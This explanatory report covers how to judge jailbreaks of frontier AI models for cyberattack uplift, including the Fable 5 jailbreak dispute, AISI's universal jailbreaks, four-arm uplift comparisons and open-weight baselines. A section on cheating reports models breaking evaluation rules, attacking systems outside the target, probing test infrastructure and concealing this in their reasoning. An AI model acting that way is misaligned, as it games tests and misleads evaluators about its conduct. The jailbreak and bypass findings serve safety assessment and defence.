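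Better filtering can greatly reduce the time needed to find each real flaw. If the model reported 20 flaws with the same 4 real ones among them, an expert would need an average of 5 hours per real flaw. The average would be the same if the list stayed at 200 but an automated test cut the expert's time to six minutes per report. A model that looks very unreliable in a chat window may therefore be useful to someone who has a program that filters out its mistakes, so an assessor should consider the tools an attacker could use to sort the list as well as the list itself.

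Anthropic's proposed severity scale lowers the rating for capability gain when an expert has to pick out the outputs that work, because the attacker still supplies the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. But assessors can raise the overall rating because of a single output if it reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is unreliable. This seems right, because 50 hours of an expert's time is little effort for a flaw that gives an attacker access to thousands of servers.

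### The claim against Fable 5

Less than two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, an anonymous jailbreaker known as "Pliny the Liberator" announced on X that he had "liberated" it. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) says Pliny is well known among AI researchers for breaking earlier models, has an online community of more than 20,000 members, and has worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. His record is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't show what this jailbreak produced.

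According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He published several screenshots and what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The system prompt adds little to the case, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a cyber risk.

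An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. After examining Pliny's examples, the company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but that this does not switch off the separate classifiers. It also said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

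The two sides disagreed partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack, which makes uplift part of the definition. In the more common sense, getting a model to answer a request it has refused is a jailbreak even if the answer is useless. By the end of the month, Anthropic itself was writing about "minor" jailbreaks that unblock nothing harmful.

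Press coverage blurred the difference between types of output. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated as fact that someone had got past the restriction on cyberattacks. That description could apply to a coaxed chat reply, a working exploit, or the separate bypass that Amazon researchers reported that month.

Outsiders could compare the text in the screenshots with public sources and judge whether it went beyond a textbook. But a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. Infobae reports that Pliny's own account involved a modified Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5, which makes Anthropic's first point plausible but doesn't settle it for any single output. Anthropic was better placed to know, because it required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. Outsiders couldn't see those records, and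 they also had to rely on the company's word about its usage review. Such a review can miss a bypass if it looks for misuse in much the same way as the safeguards that failed to stop it.

The published evidence did not show that Pliny had a working bypass for cyberattacks, but outsiders could not rule one out with what Anthropic had provided. It soon became impossible to repeat his attempt because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 and brought it back on July 1 with the improved classifier.

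## How testers show that a bypass works

Pliny's claim remained unsettled partly because he offered screenshots, which are the weakest evidence for a jailbreak. The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they show that a jailbreak works.

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot | Somebody saw this text once | Which model wrote it, and what the user typed beforehand |
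| A full transcript, with proof of which model answered | The guarded model wrote the answer | Whether the answer is right, and whether it came by luck |
| Repeated success on a fixed set of requests | The technique is reliable and covers a range of tasks | Whether the answers are any good |
| Grading by experts who don't know where each answer came from | The answers look right to people who would know | Whether they work |
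| Outputs run against a test system | This output works on that system | Whether the model can manage the rest of an attack |
| Benchmark performance kept up through long agent tasks | The model keeps its skill over many steps while jailbroken | Whether other tools do as well, and whether defenders would notice |

A transcript needs proof of its origin, such as the developer's own logs. A transcript also lets other people repeat the attempt. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of each attack so that it can reproduce and fix the problem, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.) The public rarely sees such records because publishing one would give everyone the jailbreak.

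Testers fix the list of requests in advance, because someone who picks their own examples can leave out the failures. The choice of requests can still bias the result. OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, on which Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol was bound to do badly on these prompts, so part of the gap reflects where they came from. Astra's own refusal rate is more credible, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. The tests also measured only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers.

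Expert graders may overrate an answer if they know it came from a notorious jailbreak, so a careful tester removes the labels and mixes the jailbroken answers with answers from other sources. Even then, an expert can approve an exploit that fails when someone runs it.

Testers who run the output must decide what counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model spent days looking for flaws in real, widely used software. It crashed hardened programs, but OpenAI treated each crash only as a lead. Stronger evidence had to be reproducible and include proof of harm that the testers, not the model, controlled. By that standard, GPT-5.5 found credible leads but no complete exploit, though under a looser standard the same results could have counted as several successes.

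The test system must also resemble the real one. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. If the testers had stopped at 29 hours, they would have reported a successful attack that ordinary users' browsers might have blocked.

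Long agent tasks come last in the table because real intrusions are long. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a fresh jailbreak for each one would get worse results at rapidly rising cost. A technique that works reliably on single requests can therefore still fail over a long task. If it gets through each turn 99% of the time, and the turns are independent, it gets through 200 turns in a row only 13% of the time.

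The order has exceptions. A working exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular browser would be alarming even if testers produced it only once. A high benchmark score may come from flaws that everyone patched years ago.

### The four-arm comparison

Even the strongest evidence in the table concerns only the jailbroken model. To judge what the jailbreak adds, a tester has to give the same tasks to four groups, or "arms". The scores here are invented.

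| Arm | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Guarded model, without a jailbreak | 5 |
| Jailbroken model | 55 |
| Unguarded version | 70 |
| Best alternative the attacker could use | 40 |

The capability retained is the jailbroken model's score divided by the unguarded model's score, which is 55 / 70, or 79%. The jailbreak tax is the remaining 21%. The uplift is the jailbroken model's score minus the score with the attacker's best alternative, which is 55 − 40, or 15 points. A jailbreak with no tax would give this attacker 30 points of uplift, so this one gives half of the uplift that the safeguards would otherwise block.

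Each arm helps testers avoid a different mistake. If the guarded model solved 50 tasks, it would be the best alternative, and the uplift would be only 5 points, because most of the jailbroken model's 55 solutions would be available to anyone who asked. Without the unguarded version, testers couldn't tell whether a low score meant that the jailbreak had damaged the answers or that the model had never been good at the tasks. If the best alternative solved 60 tasks instead of 40, the uplift would be −5 points, although the capability retained would still be 79%.

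Subtracting totals can understate the uplift, because the two tools may solve different tasks. Suppose the jailbroken model solves 55 tasks and the alternative solves 40, including 10 that the jailbroken model fails. Both tools then solve the same 30 tasks, and only the jailbroken model solves another 25. An attacker who uses both solves 65 tasks, which is 25 more than with the alternative alone, while subtracting the totals gives a difference of only 15. Testers should therefore publish results task by task where they safely can.

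The arms also need equal conditions, including the same number of attempts per task. Testers often count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% with five. The older GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% with five attempts, more than GPT-5.5 solved with one. A tester who gave the jailbroken model five attempts and the alternative only one could therefore report a large uplift even if the two were equally capable.

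Computing budgets have the same effect. AISI limited each attempt on these tasks to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and allowed 100 million on its cyber ranges. Performance was still improving at both limits. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. An attacker with more money than the tester may therefore get more out of either tool.

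The unguarded version can be hard to obtain, since only the developer can supply it for a closed model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a version with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. Some of CAISI's experts worked with the launch version and switched to the reduced-refusal version when the launch version refused. A version that refuses less may still refuse sometimes, which would make the jailbreak seem to preserve more of the model's capability than it does. If leftover refusals cut the unguarded score in the example from 70 to 60, the jailbreak would appear to retain 92% of the capability.

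A model can complete far more cyber tasks when its safeguards are loosened. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks asking for proof-of-concept exploits with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the configuration for approved security users. On tasks that imitate an attack to test a system's defences, it completed 7.4% and 76.9%, respectively. Daybreak Blue still has safeguards that block work outside its purpose. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed 3.5% with this configuration.

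### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Now suppose the tester picks 100 easy tasks, and every arm, including the guarded model, solves 95 of them. The capability retained is 100% and the uplift is zero, but the scores would be the same whether the jailbroken model was far better than the alternative at harder tasks or no better at all. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect. A developer could misuse the result to claim that the bypass added nothing, or a critic could misuse it to claim that the jailbreak did the model no damage.

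Current models get the top score on many older tests. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all of AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used to identify models with high cyber capability because they no longer distinguish between models.

Even ExploitBench, a much harder test, has reached this point for the strongest model. It asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into exploits. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The scoring is also generous, since a flaw earns full credit if any one of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. OpenAI uses ExploitBench to measure how much capability Astra loses under a jailbreak. But Astra can do more than these tasks require, so a jailbreak could weaken it considerably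 without lowering its score. The test would then overstate the danger of the bypass, which is a safer error than understating it.

A faulty grader can also limit the scores a model can reach. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another test of browser flaws, did this because it could not trace causes reliably enough. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check whether each submission exploited the flaw in question.

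Very hard tasks cause the opposite problem, because every arm scores near zero. Testers can avoid both problems by using tasks that range widely in difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports results at four levels of difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. On the hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges at the top level, so that level can't be used to rank them.

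### What testers found in OpenAI's models

AISI developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every request in a fixed set that OpenAI supplied, which makes it the third kind of evidence in the table. This is good evidence that the safeguards AISI first tested had a general weakness.

The result is weaker evidence about what an attacker would have gained, because forbidden content can be wrong or useless. OpenAI's later fix may also have worked, though AISI could not verify it. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified severe cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This supports the fix but doesn't confirm that it stops AISI's technique.

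According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the model's launch. Some let the model complete long agent tasks that involved finding flaws and developing exploits. AISI often developed the jailbreaks within hours, and they "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

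A company has little reason to exaggerate a result like this about its own product, but it used the cautious word "appeared" and gave no scores. AISI also had help that criminals lack. It could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy that system enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The result shows that universal jailbreaks existed and left the model's skill largely intact, but not that an outsider would have found them within hours.

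OpenAI published scores for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search found. The scores come from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model makes hundreds of tool calls.

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the early safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

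With blocking off, the jailbroken model retained 99% of its capability (83.0 / 83.6). Since the scores are well below 100%, a large loss would probably have shown. The blocking system caused the drop in the result, first to 10% and then to zero. That zero applies to one technique, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes. AISI succeeded with other techniques in every round, which is a reason not to treat the zero as a measure of the whole system.

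These results cover two of the four arms, the jailbroken model and the unguarded version. OpenAI gives no CyberGym score for the guarded model without a jailbreak or for the attacker's best alternative, so the results show how much capability the jailbroken model retains but not how much uplift it gives. A bypass that achieved the full 83.0% would add 3 percentage points if a freely available model solved 80% of the same tasks, and 53 if the free model solved 30%.

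OpenAI built both measurements into its screening of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Four private testing companies looked for jailbreaks that unblocked behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid. For cyber tasks, OpenAI's procedure first uses a small part of ExploitBench to check whether a technique unblocks more than the ordinary model allows, then runs the full benchmark to measure how much capability remains. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met the criteria. Cyber jailbreaks known from earlier models, and systematic variations on known attacks, also produced no qualifying exploits on the benchmark.

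OpenAI's own searches did find new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its staff had the advantage of seeing the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The four companies' result also doesn't rule out jailbreaks that yield some useful advice but fall short of the criteria. Astra does seem harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but the evidence is a failure to find a qualifying jailbreak in a limited search, and the testers of GPT-5.6 kept finding more jailbreaks as they continued.

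### Known flaws and planted flaws

A model may solve a task by recalling the answer from its training data, because public benchmarks often use old flaws that researchers have discussed at length online. OpenAI found a clear case on ExploitBench when it gave Astra the description and patch for a V8 flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its own code. OpenAI accepts that its ExploitBench scores may be too high for this reason.

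It therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it couldn't have memorized them.

Contamination, as researchers call this problem, affects the four arms unequally. The guarded, jailbroken and unguarded arms use the same model with the same training data, so the estimate of capability retained may be roughly right. The best alternative is a different model, and if its training data ended a year earlier, it has to work out what the jailbroken model can recall. The test will then exaggerate the uplift. Recall does help an attacker whose victim hasn't installed a patch, but so does reading the public discussion that the model learned from.

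Planted flaws avoid the problem of memory and make grading easy, as with the teacher's practice program. But they are unrealistic because there is always something to find, and somebody meant it to be findable. In real software, a model may search for days where there is nothing. Irregular's newest set of challenges therefore uses real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal. Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, failed most of the medium and hard ones.

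The test environment can also accidentally reveal the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test's software had "single_true" in its name. A hacking test would have the same weakness if a file's name revealed the answer.

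### Small numbers of runs

Long agent tasks are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in one of ten runs. The Decoder reports two out of ten, and AISI counted three in May. The model's version or settings may have changed between tests, but chance alone could explain the difference. A model whose true success rate is 20% will complete one run or none in 38% of ten-run tests, and three or more in 32%.

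If the hypothetical 15-point uplift came from one run on each of 100 tasks, its 95% confidence interval would be about 1 to 29 points, treating the two arms as independent. With 20 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would be −16 to 46 points, so the jailbreak might provide a large uplift or a negative one. Comparing the arms task by task can narrow the interval, because some tasks are hard for every model.

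Real results have similar margins of error. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% (±12.9 points) on expert tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% (±19.8 points), so the two ranges overlap. A small test of a jailbreak is more useful when it succeeds than when it fails. One working exploit proves that the jailbroken model can produce one, but after ten failures there is still a fair chance that the eleventh attempt will work.

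### Models that cheat

Models sometimes reach the goal of a test by breaking its rules. In AISI's cyber tasks, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system, by hacking within set limits. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models in its analysis had tried to get around those limits, although nobody had prompted them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs for each model.

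| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor AISI used to search the runs may have missed some cases. They also count attempts, most of which may have achieved nothing, so it would be wrong to simply subtract them from a model's score. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

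In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

Cheating can distort a four-arm comparison if one arm does it more successfully than another. Suppose that 10 of the jailbroken model's 55 successes came from reading the flag out of the test software. The model then solved only 45 tasks by hacking the target, and its uplift over the alternative falls from 15 points to 5. Whether a shortcut should count as a success depends on whether a criminal could use it. Reading the flag wouldn't help a criminal, because a real company's network has no test software with the answer in it. But a model that breaks into a neighbouring machine against the test's rules has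 shown a skill that criminals could use.

Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models didn't reliably admit it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is no more reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

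Testers can make cheating harder. The current version of ExploitGym, which has 869 exploit-writing challenges, keeps the model offline, creates a new flag for each run and has an AI judge confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw. Training may help too. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added tempting targets outside the assignment. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

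AISI still has people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. As far as it knows, none of its published scores came from a model cheating, but it warns that pressure to keep up with new releases may leave outside testers too little time for this checking.

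## Open-weight models as the point of comparison

In a four-arm comparison, the attacker's best alternative is now often an open-weight model. Some people conclude from this that jailbreaks of closed models hardly matter. Their argument has three premises: an open-weight model can do the task that the jailbreak unblocks, attackers can get that model and would use it, and it does the task about as cheaply and reliably as the jailbroken model. If all three are true, fixing the jailbreak leaves attackers almost as dangerous as before.

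In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models, and that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Anthropic made a narrower version of this argument about the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, pointing out that other models had reproduced the researchers' findings. Anthropic's version is easier to defend because the argument's premises can be true of one task and false of another.

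### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most direct test of whether open-weight models can do the same tasks. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when they came out.

AISI gave the open-weight models 70 narrow tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as exploiting a website or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 are for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 are for someone with one to three years in security, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for someone with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran them on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated company network. It then looked for closed models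 with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar scores on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on those tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Progress through The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
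| Cost of a full-length run on the network | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost of a task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the network implies a lag of more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, since it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

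GLM-5.2 matched the older closed models at all four levels of difficulty, but the top level had only eight tasks, so each task changes the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI also warns that its results cover only cybersecurity. The lag seems to differ between fields. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's separate cyber index.

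### Similar averages, different hard tasks

Two models can have similar average scores even if only one can finish a difficult attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 did well on short tasks, including some that required several steps of exploitation. But on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, it often got through the early stages and never finished, while the three closed models did better. Irregular attributes the gap mainly to the difficulty of sustaining a long attack, and found little difference in technical sophistication.

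The gap is also large in exploit writing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise rates the model's overall cyber skill as similar to Opus 4.6's, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the best closed models of the time on both of CAISI's main cyber tests. CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers and similar outer safeguards for these tests.

| Model | ExploitBench: share of exploit milestones reached | CTF-Archive: share of hacking challenges solved |
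|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

On ExploitBench, a jailbreak that kept all of Mythos Preview's capability would therefore have given someone with GLM-5.2 almost 36 points of uplift. CAISI gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the browser engine. Its scores aren't comparable with the 100% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI counts only exploits that run the model's own code.

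That last step matters most to an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had measured before. But Kimi K3 ran its own code on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Reaching a third of the milestones may help a skilled exploit writer, but a beginner needs the finished exploit.

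On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the network in one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 also solved some of the multi-stage scenarios that had defeated GLM-5.2. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model of any kind had solved one.

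The comparison changed again within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own score of 84.5% on CyberGym. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, with blocking switched off, scored 83.0% on the same benchmark. If the two scores are comparable, the jailbreak would give no uplift on this benchmark to anyone who already has GLM-5.3. However, each company ran its own tests, possibly with different budgets and tools, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 trails both Sol and Fable 5 on ExploitBench.

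There is also evidence that GLM-5.3 can finish a real exploit. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits from such fixes for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would have had to click only once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test in which the model worked autonomously. Firefox and Chrome are different targets, so the result doesn't contradict Kimi K3's failures on Chrome's engine. But an assessor who concluded in July that no open-weight model could write a complete browser exploit would have had to revise that conclusion by November.

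### Whether attackers can and would use them

Safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop an attacker. AISI's testing went ahead "largely unimpeded" by them. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes similar findings by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. This shows a large difference in safeguards, but it also leaves the comparison of the two models' hacking skills incomplete.

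CAISI's results qualify the finding that GLM-5.2 refuses nothing. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, which state no such purpose. Its safeguards therefore work mostly against users who say they intend harm. CAISI points out that anyone who runs the model privately can remove even those refusals.

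Running such a model privately takes many times the memory of an ordinary computer. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, which need about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, as in the version CAISI used. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An attacker can rent suitable servers, but this costs money and leaves records with the hosting company. Criminals can also buy ready-made models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that sellers on darknet forums were already offering models built for hacking, to run on private infrastructure, in early 2025.

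There is less evidence about which models attackers choose. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. However, open-source agent software can run closed models as well as open-weight ones.

Uren describes a lone hacker with little skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of the usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, but none stopped him for long. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model small enough to run locally.

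The hacker stayed with well-known products, which supports Williams and colleagues' doubt that attackers would switch. But he met so little resistance that he had no reason to look for anything else. Better safeguards might have stopped him or led him to switch to Qwen. He also relied on the models for much of the technical work, so a less reliable model could have reduced his number of victims more than it would reduce an expert's, because an expert can correct the model's mistakes.

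### Price per run and price per success

Open-weight models are cheap to run. By AISI's figures, an attacker could buy about 71 full-length runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also predicted that Kimi K3 would cost much more than other open-weight models.

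An attacker cares more about the average cost of a success, which is the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Suppose an open-weight model costs $46 a run and completes a network once in ten attempts, while a jailbroken closed model costs $85 a run and succeeds six times in ten. Each success then costs an average of $460 with the open-weight model and about $142 with the closed one. If V4-Pro never gets beyond a certain step, 71 runs won't help. Failed attempts also risk detection, which The Last Ones doesn't penalise.

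For short tasks, the open-weight model may well be cheaper by either measure. AISI compared cost per task only on tasks that both models solved every time, and GLM-5.2 cost 60% less than Opus 4.6 on these. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents.

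Those two tests show how much results depend on the software around the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on Semgrep's test, which measures how well a system finds a common kind of access-control flaw. Two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, and Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's tools. A skilled group with good software may therefore get more from an open-weight model than a beginner gets from a jailbroken chatbot. An assessor should test both models with the best tools that the attacker in question could build or buy.

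### Training the open-weight model for misuse

AISI, CAISI and Irregular tested open-weight models more or less as released, but an attacker can train a downloaded model further. Wallace and colleagues accounted for this when they assessed gpt-oss for OpenAI in 2025, and their method is still a good example of how to measure an open-weight baseline.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably reducing its general ability. They then trained it on 264 hacking exercises, giving it a command line, security tools and a web browser. They blocked web pages that contained solutions and held back a set of professional-level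 exercises for the final test.

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. Its score on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version remained below OpenAI's closed model o3. Other methods, such as letting the model choose among several next steps, added at most four percentage points. On five small simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Removing the refusals did not change the cyber results because gpt-oss had never refused those tests. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

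In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but in cybersecurity they compared it only with o3. They also didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. In 2025, gpt-oss couldn't complete an attack on a small simulated network, even after OpenAI had trained it for hacking. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on another simulated network without any such training by the testers, although it succeeded only once in ten attempts. The networks differ, so these two results don't give a rate of progress. But an assessment that used gpt-oss as the best open-weight alternative today would greatly exaggerate the uplift from a jailbreak.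 GLM-5.3's scores also suggest that specialised training may now achieve more than it did for gpt-oss, although Z.ai also made other changes between versions.

### The months before open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models lag closed ones by several months, so the open-weight argument fails for the newest closed models, where a jailbreak could do the most harm. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones in AISI's July study, yet only the newer Astra models have solved Zero Energy. No published evidence shows that an open-weight model comes close to Astra's result. A jailbreak that released Astra's full skill would therefore give attackers capabilities they couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model.

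If the lag of six to seven months also applied to Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear in March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI says that its lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jump in cyber skill it measured in closed models in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3, announced in August, was on Epoch's index at about the level of the best closed models in early 2026, before that jump.

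The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 did so in July, a gap of about three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An open-weight model may be good enough for an attacker who can fail many times before succeeding, but one who gets a single chance at a well-guarded target still has reason to jailbreak a closed model.

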